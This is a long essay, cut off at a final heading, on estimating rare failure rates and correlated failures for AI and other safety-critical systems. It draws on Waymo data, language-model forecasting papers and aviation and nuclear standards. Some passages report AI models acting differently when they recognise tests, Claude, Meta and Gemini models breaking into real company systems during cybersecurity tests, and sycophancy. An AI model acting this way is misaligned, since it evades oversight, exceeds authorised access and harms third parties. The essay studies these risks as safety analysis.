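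The same arithmetic once seemed to make proving the safety of driverless cars impractical. In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, estimated that the cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death just to show, with 95% confidence, that they were no deadlier than human drivers. The estimate follows from the rule of three, since American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and 3 divided by that rate is 275 million. A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, would have needed more than twelve years. Services carrying paying passengers have since greatly increased the number of miles driven.

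### What Waymo's record shows

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo reported in September that its cars had been in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance in the same cities, a reduction of 82%. The rates per million miles were 0.67 for Waymo and 3.77 for human drivers.

Waymo shows its 95% confidence intervals as error bars on graphs, but its published figures can be used to approximate them. The figures imply about 183 injury crashes, compared with about 1,024 for human drivers. If the human rate is exact, the 95% interval for the reduction runs from 79% to 85%. For crashes with a serious injury or a death, the counts are about 3 and 58, a reduction of 95% with an interval from 85% to 99%.

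*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), reached similar results from an earlier part of the record. It compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with human driving in the same areas. People leave many crashes unreported, while companies had to report even trivial contact. The researchers therefore read descriptions of 736 crashes involving various companies' self-driving vehicles and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Driverless Waymo cars were in 64 of the crashes judged reportable, which put Waymo's crash rate 68% below the human rate (95% interval 60% to 75%). Its rate of crashes with nonfatal injuries was 81% lower (interval 68% to 89%).

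That last interval, based on 14 crashes, is 21 percentage points wide, while the interval from about 183 crashes is 6 points wide. With 13 times as many independent events, an interval should shrink to about 28% of its width, which matches the difference here even though the two studies used different methods. Pooling works here because most crashes have little to do with one another.

The choice of comparison now matters more than sampling error. Waymo adjusts the human injury rate on the assumption that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without that adjustment, the reduction would be about 74%, which is outside the interval from 79% to 85%. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes were empty, so there were fewer people to injure. Neither problem comes close to reversing the result. Crashes in which an airbag inflated were also down by 82%. That comparison uses no adjustment for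 unreported crashes, and Waymo's airbags inflate even when the car is empty.

Local results vary more. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports a 76% reduction in all crashes in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, and a slightly higher rate than for human drivers in Austin, where the sample was small. Teoh and colleagues caution that the results may not hold in new places.

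Deaths are still too rare for a firm comparison. Waymo acknowledges that it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant finding on them, and does not report them separately. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal Waymo crashes in the 50 million miles they studied, but at the human rate of 0.022 per million miles there would have been only about one. Zero crashes over that distance gives a 95% upper limit of 0.06 per million miles, nearly three times the human rate. Over 271 million miles, human drivers would be in about six fatal crashes. Even if Waymo's cars had been in only two, drivers with the human rate would have two or fewer by chance more than one time in twenty.

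To gather other evidence about deaths, Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. The value of that result depends on how realistic the simulation is.

The record is weaker still on a failure of the whole fleet. It pools many versions of the software, so it reflects their average performance rather than that of the next update. A bad update or a cyberattack could also affect every car on the same day, so experience with such failures is better counted in years or updates than in miles. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in 2020. Even if no fleet-wide failure had hurt anyone in the six years since, the rule of three would show with 95% confidence only that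 such failures happen no more than once every two years on average. Doubling the number of cars would double the miles but leave this limit unchanged, because it depends on the years of operation.

### Forecasting rare behaviour

Counting only passes and failures discards information about how close each pass came to failure. A tester can recover some of that information for a language model by running the same query many times and counting how often the model misbehaves.

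Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this frequency the query's elicitation probability. They found that the highest elicitation probability in a set of queries tends to rise predictably as the set grows, with its negative logarithm falling as a power of the number of queries. Suppose the most dangerous query in 100 has a 1 in 100 million chance of producing harmful instructions, and the most dangerous in 1,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance. The negative base-10 logarithm has halved from 8 to 4. If it halves again with each tenfold increase in queries, the most dangerous query in 10,000 has a 1 in 100 chance, and the most dangerous in 100,000 has a 1 in 10 chance. A developer who saw no failures in 1,000 queries would then have good reason to expect some after release.

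To test the method, the researchers had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They fitted the trend to the ten highest probabilities in samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, then forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both, mostly by measuring how likely each model was to produce one specific harmful answer.

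The forecasts missed by a factor of about 50 on average, compared with about 250 for a simpler statistical model. They were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. They were too low in 34% of cases, while the simpler model's forecasts were too low in 72%. When the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. The forecasts were also fairly accurate in other experiments, which tested how system prompts affected a model's choices in multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown.

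This is much more than 1,000 passes alone could show, but a factor of ten separates a tolerated risk of 1 in 10,000 from an unacceptable risk of 1 in 1,000. Jones and colleagues also leave uncertainty estimates to future work, so the method gives a failure probability without a confidence level. The simulated deployments were at most about a thousand times the size of the tests, whereas real ones can involve billions of queries. Jones and colleagues think the trend would extend that far, but checking this would be expensive.

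Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied the narrower problem of how often small models would choose one particular word or word fragment, given artificially generated prompts. They tested two importance-sampling methods, which search for prompts that trigger the rare output and then correct for how unusual those prompts are. They also tested two methods that extrapolate from the model's internal activity on ordinary prompts. In one of the models, the importance-sampling methods had average error scores of 2.2 and 3.3, compared with 3.8 and 5.8 for the extrapolation methods and 6.5 for a constant guess.

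*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) later found weaknesses in both approaches. Importance sampling often finds no trigger for the rarest outputs and so estimates their probability as zero, which is the most dangerous error in a safety case. Extrapolation tends to overestimate rare events, because a model's internal activity produces more extreme values than the method assumes. The paper proposes a scoring rule suited to probabilities that span many orders of magnitude, and a new estimator that breaks a rare event into a series of less rare steps. For example, a one-in-a-million event might be split into six steps, each with a 1 in 10 chance given the one before. Taking 1,000 samples at each step would require 6,000 in total, compared with 3 million under the rule of three. The tester still needs a score that measures how close an output is to the harmful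 one, and that score may miss a dangerous behaviour that arises in an unexpected way.

### Repeated tries on the same question

The formula for n gives a number of independent trials, and asking a model the same question again may not count as an independent trial. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 short tasks that most people find easy, such as counting mugs in a picture. The tasks are grouped into 136 families, each with an original question and three close variants. The best five models answered 96% to 98% of the tasks correctly on a single try. When they had to be right on four tries at each of the four versions, they succeeded on an average of 86% of the families (range 80.5% to 92.4%).

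If all 16 tries were independent, a model that was right 97% of the time would get all 16 right in only 61% of the families. The models did better because their errors cluster on particular questions. GPT-6.2 Astra, the top scorer, was right 97.8% of the time on one try and right four times in a row on 97.5% of the questions. If its errors had been independent, the second figure would have been 91.5%. On any given question, it is nearly always right or nearly always wrong. A tester who put 1,000 questions to it ten times each would therefore have the equivalent of closer to 1,000 independent trials than 10,000.

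Changing the wording or the picture adds more information. Failure on one variant only weakly predicted failure on the others, with correlations between 0.09 and 0.20 among the best twelve models. By the formula for pooled risks, four variants therefore count as about three independent questions. The weak correlation increases the effective sample size, but it also means that passing one variant gives limited assurance about the next. When one of these models failed any variant in a family, it usually failed only one of the four.

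These figures are not everyday failure rates, because the researchers kept only tasks that at least one model had failed during development. People working alone answered only 90.8% of the original questions correctly, and the best models beat that on a single try. But a safety case that relies on a model doing something correctly every time needs the consistency figure, which a single-try score doesn't show.

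### When the tests differ from real use

Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and real queries come from the same source, and the formula for n depends on this too. A developer can approximately meet this assumption for everyday errors by sampling test queries from past conversations or a small trial release. Those queries become less representative as people find new uses for the model.

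Even a small gap between the tests and real use matters when the claimed probability of failure is low. Suppose 3 million failure-free trials support an upper limit of one in a million, but one real use in 10,000 is of a kind that the tests never included. If nothing is known about those uses, the system might fail on all of them, and the limit for overall use rises to about 1 in 10,000. Running a hundred times as many tests of the old kind would barely lower that limit.

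Attackers deliberately widen the gap between testing and use. A phrase that unlocks dangerous instructions might turn up by chance in one conversation in a billion, so random testing would almost certainly miss it. Once somebody finds and publishes the phrase, every attacker can use it, and the probability of failure in use rises enormously even though the model has not changed.

A capable model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it otherwise would. If it recognises 99% of the tests, only 30,000 of the 3 million trials show how it acts when it believes the situation is real, and they support a limit of 1 in 10,000. If it recognises all of them, no number of trials is enough. Testers can make their scenarios more realistic and check whether the model can tell them from real conversations.

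Realistic tests are easiest to run for the least serious harms. A tester can check how a model handles refunds with real requests, because a wrong refund does little damage. But nobody can responsibly give a model a real chance to release a pathogen or seize control of a data centre. Tests for these harms have to be staged, and the features that make them safe may also reveal that they are tests.

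Developers can instead search for failures directly, by optimising prompts or retraining a copy of the model to misbehave. Jones and colleagues warn that such searches can find failures too rare to occur in practice and can miss real ones by looking in the wrong place. A long search that finds no failures is evidence of safety, but it isn't a random sample of future use, so the formula can't convert it into a confidence level and someone has to judge how strong that evidence is.

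## How often AI failures occur together

The calculations for pooling and testing are too optimistic if failures that look separate share a cause. Engineers encountered this problem long before language models existed, when they tried to make software safer by having several teams each write a version of the same program. A computer would run all the versions and act on the majority answer. If two versions each failed on one input in 1,000, and they failed independently, they would fail together on one input in a million.

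### Separately written programs

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program from the same specification without discussing it with each other. The program used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Knight and Leveson ran each version on the same million test cases and compared its output with that of another program they trusted.

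The versions were very reliable on their own. Six never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the tests. But two or more failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the 126 expected if failures were independent. On two tests, eight versions failed. One version from California failed on all 323 tests that one version from Virginia failed, although the California version failed on fewer than one test in 1,000 overall.

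Several students had made the same subtle mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is either zero or 180 degrees. About half of the faults appeared in two or more versions.

Adding a second version still helped. The published counts imply that a randomly chosen version failed on about 700 tests in a million, and a random pair failed together on about 13. That is a 54-fold improvement, but it would have been about 1,900-fold if the versions had failed independently.

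The programs were short, and Knight and Leveson warned that the result might not extend to other software. Supporters of the method criticised the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answer that some critics had described it inaccurately, and that the experiment had tested only whether versions fail independently.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained how programs can fail together even if their authors never communicate. Let θ(x) be the share of programmers whose program would fail on input x. A single program fails on a random input with probability p, the average of θ. Two programs both fail on x with probability θ(x)², so their chance of failing together on a random input is

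p² + Var(θ)

The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard. Suppose each input in the hardest 1% makes one program in ten fail, and the other inputs cause no failures. On average, each program then fails on one input in 1,000, but two programs both fail on one in 10,000, rather than the one in a million expected if their failures were independent.

Majority voting makes failure more likely on the hardest inputs, those that most programmers get wrong. If 60% of programmers get an input wrong, a majority of three programs gets it wrong 64.8% of the time, and adding more programs pushes that figure towards 100%.

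### Measurements across language models

AI companies build their models separately, as the students did, but the models may still get the same questions wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined how often models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. On a leaderboard with 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figures were 42% and 13%.

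On the larger leaderboard, models from the same company agreed about 7 percentage points more often, and models that shared a base architecture agreed about 8 points more often. Models of similar size also agreed more, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies with different architectures.

These rates cover only cases where two models are both wrong, and do not measure how often that happens. A hiring simulation by Kim and colleagues comes closer to measuring a harm in deployment. Each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms had ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would have received no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% received none. Some of those applicants were presumably a poor fit for the job, so shared error does not explain the whole difference.

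*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) measured similarity among 130 models. Its score is zero if two models agree only as often as independent models of the same accuracy would. The researchers compared each model with others of similar accuracy from different developers, and found that more accurate models were more similar to each other. Differences in question difficulty explained little of this trend. The researchers used only multiple-choice tests and did not establish why capable models make similar mistakes.

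Three papers from 2026 directly measured the correlation between models' errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two responses. One of their panels was GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, and another was five small models with public weights. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The last column of the table applies the formula for pooled risks.

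| Source | Models | Average correlation between errors | Equivalent number of independent models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 from seven families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 5 small open models | 0.20 | 2.8 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 3 leading models | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | 3 well-known models | 0.77 | 1.2 |

All nine of Kohli's models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, instead of the 99.99% expected from independent judges. However, Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, and a third of the items came from those on which people disagreed most. Some of the models' "errors" may therefore be defensible readings. Forecasting errors are also hard to interpret, because an unexpected event makes all sensible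 forecasters wrong in the same direction. But *The Oracle's Fingerprint* gives a typical error correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, so surprise alone probably doesn't explain the models' 0.77.

Hossain and colleagues found that adding small, weaker models to a panel of leading ones made the panel more independent and somewhat more accurate. The two groups' errors had a correlation of only 0.07. Adding five small models to six leading ones raised the equivalent number of independent models from 1.9 to 3.8, and the accuracy of a majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5%. But GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 reached 93.3% on their own. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote among 15 models scored 84.3% on questions about Colombian law, below the best single model's 90.5%.

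### When every check fails

A developer may use one model to check another, in which case the dangerous outcome is that both accept something false. Suppose the two models wrongly accept false claims with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ. The chance that both accept a false claim is

p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1−p₁)p₂(1−p₂)]

In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) use this formula to explain why pairing models from different families did little to reduce shared errors. They tested 15 open models from five families, reading each model's verdict from its internal activity. Pairs from different families had a lower correlation than pairs from the same family (0.26 versus 0.36), but the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower (8.9% versus 9.8%). With another way of reading the verdicts, that share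 was slightly higher for pairs from different families.

If two checkers each accept 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both accept the same false claim 9.8% of the time. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%, while keeping it at 0.36 and lowering each checker's error rate to 15% reduces it to 6.8%. Correlation matters much more when errors are rare. If each checker misses one false claim in 1,000, one in a million would get past both if their errors were independent, but about one in 3,800 would at a correlation of 0.26.

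If a safety case relies on more than two safeguards, the correlations between pairs don't determine how often all of them fail at once. Suppose three models are each wrong on half of the questions, and any two are both wrong on a quarter. All three could be wrong on a quarter of the questions or on none.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 language models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 were wrong on 17 problems, or 5.2% (95% interval 3.0% to 8.1%). The one-factor statistical model that bank regulators use predicted 2.1% when fitted to the correlations between pairs of language models. Fitting each pair's correlation separately raised the prediction only to 2.3%.

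An error in the answer key would look like a failure shared by all 67 models, and with only 17 cases, a few such errors would matter. The rate of shared failure also depended on the question format. When models had to write their own answers to a set of graduate science questions, every model tested failed on the same 12.7% of them, a far higher share than when the same questions were multiple-choice. Multiple-choice tests can hide shared ignorance because each model has some chance of guessing correctly.

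### Copies of one model

Copies of the same model share more errors than different models do. For *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) collected 2.5 million answers from 15 open models to 529 questions that call for a rough numerical estimate. The errors had a correlation of 0.91 between two answers from the same model and 0.59 between answers from two different models. Thirty answers from one model were equivalent to about 1.1 independent answers, and combining them typically reduced the error by only 1.7%.

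When the researchers held the question constant, the remaining differences between a model's answers were uncorrelated. Copies of the model erred together because they faced the same question with the same weights, which matches Eckhardt and Lee's explanation. Debate between copies reduced the spread of answers within a team by 93% but left the shared error in place, so their closer agreement was no reason to be more confident in their answers.

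People mostly ask different questions in deployment, so the 0.91 figure is not the correlation between two users' failures. Suppose a model always fails on 1% of questions and never on the rest. Two copies given the same question always succeed or fail together, but two copies given unrelated questions both fail one time in 10,000, as two independent systems would. Identical weights therefore correlate failures across users only if something else, such as similar questions, makes the failures coincide.

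Failures can occur together when many people give the model the same difficult input. If a model normally fails on 1% of requests, and a news event led 20% of users to send one that it fails on, the overall failure rate would rise to about 21% that day. An attacker can cause this deliberately, because a prompt that defeats one copy's safeguards will usually work on the others. A company can also introduce the same fault into every copy with an update, as OpenAI did with the sycophantic version of GPT-4o. Shared inputs and attacks can cause simultaneous failures even after the model has behaved well for months, so a long record of independent failures doesn't rule them out.

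### Incidents in deployed systems

In June 2026, Waymo recalled almost 4,000 cars because their software could fail to recognise construction zones and closed ramps on freeways. The federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, found the fault in all of them, according to ABC13 Houston's *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026).

On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles restricted Waymo's freeway driving. Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) reports that three cars had entered an active construction closure, and that the problem had continued despite corrective steps after similar incidents in May. The regulator also cited a separate incident involving highway patrol cars. Waymo then paused freeway rides everywhere it offered them: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar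 Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026).

Later that month, Waymo issued two more recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for junctions where a person directs traffic. The recalls covered 4,488 cars, the whole fleet, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane problem, and was still developing a remedy, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*.

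Every car had the weakness, but the cars met closed lanes at different times and places, so the dangerous events came a few at a time and regulators could act before anyone was hurt. In the San Francisco power cut, the cars shared a trigger as well as software, so they got into difficulty at the same time. Waymo's response to the freeway problem also shows that preventing one kind of harm can cause correlated losses of another kind. Passengers in five areas lost freeway rides because of incidents in one of them.

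A shared update can also spread an incomplete fix. In November 2025, Waymo finished updating its cars to stop them from passing stopped school buses with flashing lights. A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that most of the known incidents happened after the update. That may be partly because the cars were observed for longer and drove more after the update, rather than because the fix failed.

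The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 was much larger, although it did not involve a language model. CrowdStrike, a security company, sent a faulty update to Windows computers that ran its software. A bug in the company's automated check had let the update through. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines crashed, which was fewer than 1% of all Windows machines but enough to ground flights and disrupt hospitals and banks around the world. Withdrawing an update quickly doesn't always undo its effects quickly. CrowdStrike withdrew this one after 78 minutes, but many of the computers could not restart properly and had to be repaired by hand.

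In the summer of 2026, models from several developers entered real companies' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic disclosed four incidents involving its Claude models. The test instructions described a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt to conceal anything in the four cases. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real systems during tests (CNN, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, 2026; The Indian Express, *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*, 2026).

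The similarity suggests a cause shared across companies, but that cause may not lie only in the models. The developers were all testing whether their models could break into computers, and a mistake in setting up such a test can expose real systems regardless of which model is being tested.

To calculate a failure rate or a correlation from these incidents, we would need to know how many opportunities for failure there were. Four break-ins would be a rate of 10% in 40 tests but 0.01% in 40,000. Failures that happen together are also more likely to be reported publicly. Eight million computers crashing at once is international news, but the same number of separate crashes over a year would attract little attention. The incidents show that common-cause failures happen in widely used systems, but not what share of all failures they make up.

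### From benchmark errors to catastrophes

Correlations between models' errors on benchmarks are weak evidence of how often catastrophic failures would occur together. Most benchmark errors come from a lack of knowledge or skill, whereas an AI catastrophe might require a very capable model, a harmful goal or user, and the failure of several safeguards. For example, comparing two models' mistakes in mathematics may not show whether they share a tendency to deceive their developers.

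The correlation between two models' errors on a benchmark, where errors are common, doesn't determine how often their rare failures would coincide. Kohli's models were wrong about a third of the time, and their errors had a correlation of 0.39. If those errors followed the bell-curve model from banking, the same underlying connection would give a correlation of only about 0.01 for failures that happen once in a million uses. But if two models behave as one system 39% of the time and independently otherwise, the correlation stays at 0.39 however rare failures become. Both assumptions fit the benchmark result, but under the second, one-in-a-million failures would coincide about forty times as often. Chen's result is a reason not to rely on the bell curve, but it comes from mathematics problems that models fail far more often than once in a million.

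### Harms that look close to independent

Many everyday harms still seem close to independent. If a chatbot gives one customer the wrong refund and another a bad recipe in response to unrelated questions, neither mistake makes the other more likely. Most of Waymo's crashes also appear to have had local causes. Failures are close to independent only while the software stays the same, no event sends many users the same difficult input, nobody is attacking the system, and one failure doesn't spread to other people, for example through software that thousands of companies reuse.

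An operator can check for shared causes by counting serious errors each day. If a system makes an average of 400 a day and they are rare and independent, the daily count should have a standard deviation of about 20. If the standard deviation is 60 even after the operator allows for changes in traffic, the variance is nine times what it would be if the errors were independent. By the formula for pooled risks, the system then averages out risk only as well as if it had one-ninth as many uses, all independent. But the check can detect only shared causes that have already acted. If a flaw surfaces only once a decade, the errors could look independent for years.

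## Limits set for large accidents in other industries

Regulators in aviation, construction and nuclear power have long had to decide how unlikely a severe failure must be, including one that disables several safeguards at once. When the possible consequences are worse, they mostly lower the probability they tolerate and require more rigorous work, and they rarely raise a numerical confidence level.

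### Aviation

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves aircraft designs in the United States. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) sorts failures of an airliner's systems into five classes and limits each failure's average probability per flight hour.

| Class | Typical effect | Limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | none |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
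| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

The one-in-a-billion figure began as a rough calculation for Concorde in the 1960s. British officials put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that a tenth of them came from the design of aircraft systems. They therefore wanted fewer than one accident from system design in 10 million hours. Adding up every hazard proved impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the limit equally among them, which gave each a limit of one in a billion hours. The FAA has kept the figure because aircraft designed this way have had acceptable safety records. The limit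 is the same whether a crash would kill 20 people or 500.

Besides meeting the numerical limit, an aircraft must be designed so that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, however improbable the manufacturer thinks that failure is. The FAA allows only narrow exceptions, such as a failure that any knowledgeable and experienced person would agree would not occur. Manufacturers may not use probabilities to make that judgement. A "single failure" includes any set of failures that the manufacturer cannot show to be independent. If one software bug could disable two computers, the second computer does not count as a backup against that bug.

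Some failures stay hidden until another one occurs. If a catastrophe needs two failures, and one of them could go unnoticed for more than one flight, the hidden failure may have at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of being present, and the other may occur at most about once in 100,000 flight hours. The combination must still meet the one-in-a-billion limit, so if the hidden failure has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being present, the other may occur at most once in a million flight hours. The separate limits prevent a manufacturer from basing nearly its whole argument on one very strong claim.

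Butler and Finelli calculated that nobody can test complex software for long enough to show a failure rate of one in a billion hours. The FAA instead accepts evidence about how developers built and checked the software, and it expects more rigour where a malfunction would do more harm. The industry's software standard, DO-178C, has five levels. Developers must meet 71 objectives if a failure could be catastrophic (level A), 62 if it could be major (level C) and none if it would not affect safety (level E). At level A, 30 of the objectives require independent checking, compared with 5 at level C. Regulators presumably have more confidence in level A software, but the standard attaches no failure rate to any level, and nobody states how much more confident regulators are.

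These limits depend on putting each failure in the right class. Boeing rated a malfunction of MCAS, software that could push down the nose of its 737 MAX, as only "major" in normal flight, because it assumed that pilots would respond correctly within seconds. MCAS relied on a single sensor. Two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. A stricter limit for catastrophic failures might not have helped, because neither that limit nor the ban on single failures applied to malfunctions rated "major". Congress later told the FAA to emphasise clear documentation of failure modes and pilots' response times, and the 2024 guidance does so.

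### Structures

A structural engineer compares a building's strength with the load on it, both of which are uncertain. The reliability index, β, is the average margin of strength over load divided by the margin's standard deviation. If the margin follows a bell curve, the probability of failure is N(−β), where N is the same function as in the bank model.

The European standard EN 1990 sets three reliability classes. These are the minimum values that its 2002 edition recommends.

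| Class | Typical buildings | β, one year | Chance of failure in a year | β, 50 years | Chance in 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RC1 | Farm buildings, greenhouses | 4.2 | 1 in 75,000 | 3.3 | 1 in 2,100 |
| RC2 | Homes, offices | 4.7 | 1 in 770,000 | 3.8 | 1 in 14,000 |
| RC3 | Grandstands, concert halls | 5.2 | 1 in 10 million | 4.3 | 1 in 120,000 |

Each class is about ten times stricter than the one before. Few designers calculate these probabilities themselves. One method in the standard is to multiply the design loads by 0.9 for the lowest class and 1.1 for the highest. The standard also recommends more supervision as the class rises, so designers may check their own work on a greenhouse, but a separate organisation should check a grandstand.

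EN 1990 presents the probabilities as notional figures that help make design rules consistent. They are not forecasts of how often buildings will collapse, because collapses depend heavily on human error, which the calculation leaves out.

Statistical confidence plays a small part in the standard. Engineers often need to use tests to estimate the strength that 95% of specimens of a material would exceed. The standard's method gives roughly 75% confidence in that estimate, whether the material is for a greenhouse or a grandstand.

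### Nuclear power

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) judges safety cases against pairs of numbers. It treats a risk above the higher number as unacceptable, and its inspectors do not normally seek improvements below the lower one. For accidents at one site that kill 100 or more people, the numbers are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million per year. ONR also limits how often accidents may happen, based on the radiation dose that someone outside the site could receive. Each tenfold increase in dose lowers the tolerated frequency tenfold, down to 1 in 10,000 per year for the largest doses.

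The count of 100 deaths includes cancers over the following century, and most of them would probably come from very low doses to very many people. ONR uses the count as a stand-in for wider harm, such as environmental damage and cleanup costs. But an accident that kills 10,000 people falls under the same limit as one that kills 100, so the target has the same weakness as value at risk.

Of these regulators, ONR comes closest to requiring more confidence for more severe accidents. An operator should show that potential severe accidents have been "practically eliminated", meaning that they are either physically impossible or extremely unlikely "with a high degree of confidence". Meeting a probability target is not enough to show this. ONR does not give a number for high confidence.

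ONR also treats uncertainty differently depending on the kind of analysis. For faults that might reasonably occur, generally those more frequent than 1 in 100,000 per year, operators make cautious assumptions and show that the safety systems would cope. They use best estimates when they compare a whole plant's risk with the numerical targets. A best estimate can easily be too low, so a plant can meet the target for 100 deaths without anyone being 95% confident that its true risk is below the limit.

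In July 2026, ONR published a draft of its new *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026) for consultation. The draft keeps both figures for 100 or more deaths, but calls them a "risk indicator" instead of a target. Operators must be more rigorous as the risk rises, or as the hazard rises if the risk is uncertain. They should also make assumptions cautious enough to give "the required level of confidence", but the draft again doesn't give a number for this. ONR (2026) plans to publish the final version by the end of the year, and to update its risk framework after a government panel reports on how much nuclear risk is tolerable.

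In 1986, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set safety goals relative to the risks that people already face. Under these goals, a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1% to its neighbours' risk of accidental death, and the same limit applies to their risk of fatal cancer. At the time, the limits were about 1 in 2 million per year for accidental death and 1 in 500,000 per year for fatal cancer. The NRC's staff also use a guideline of 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year for severe damage to the core. The 1986 goals concern the average person near the plant, so they do not become stricter if an accident could kill more people.

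The NRC uses mean estimates to compare plants with its goals, so some of the analysts' uncertainty counts as risk. If they see a 10% chance that a reactor's core-damage frequency is 1 in 1,000 per year, that possibility alone brings the mean up to the guideline of 1 in 10,000, even if the most likely figure is 1 in a million.

### The 95/95 rule

Nuclear engineers set an explicit confidence level when they simulate accidents. If a pipe breaks and a reactor loses cooling water, the metal tubes around the fuel heat up. American rules limit the tubes' peak temperature to about 1,204°C. Engineers don't know exactly how quickly heat would escape or how much power the fuel would be producing, so they run a computer model many times, drawing the uncertain inputs at random each time. The usual standard is 95/95, which means 95% confidence that at least 95% of possible cases stay within the limit.

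A random run has a 0.95 chance of staying below the 95th-percentile temperature, which is the temperature that 95% of all cases stay below. The chance that all n runs stay below it is 0.95ⁿ, which is 5.1% for 58 runs and 4.8% for 59. With 59 runs, the chance that the hottest one reaches at least the 95th percentile is therefore above 95%. If the hottest run stays under 1,204°C, the engineers can claim with 95% confidence that at least 95% of all cases would. The statistician Samuel Wilks published the underlying result in 1941. It holds for any number of uncertain inputs and any continuous distribution of temperatures.

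To cover a share γ of cases with confidence C, engineers need at least ln(1 − C) / ln(γ) runs, all within the limit.

| Share of cases covered | Runs for 95% confidence | Runs for 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 59 | 135 |
| 99% | 299 | 688 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 6,905 |

A 99.9/99.9 standard therefore needs 117 times as many runs as 95/95, mostly because it covers more cases.

The 95/95 standard lets up to 5% of cases exceed the temperature limit, but these are cases in which a pipe has already broken. If a pipe breaks once in 10,000 years, a break that also exceeds the limit should happen no more than about once in 200,000 years, and the containment building may still hold the radiation. An AI developer who applied 95/95 to the last safeguard before a catastrophe would be accepting a failure rate of up to 5% with no other safeguard to contain a failure.

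The 95% confidence does not allow for errors that all 59 runs share, such as an important physical process missing from the model.

### As low as reasonably practicable

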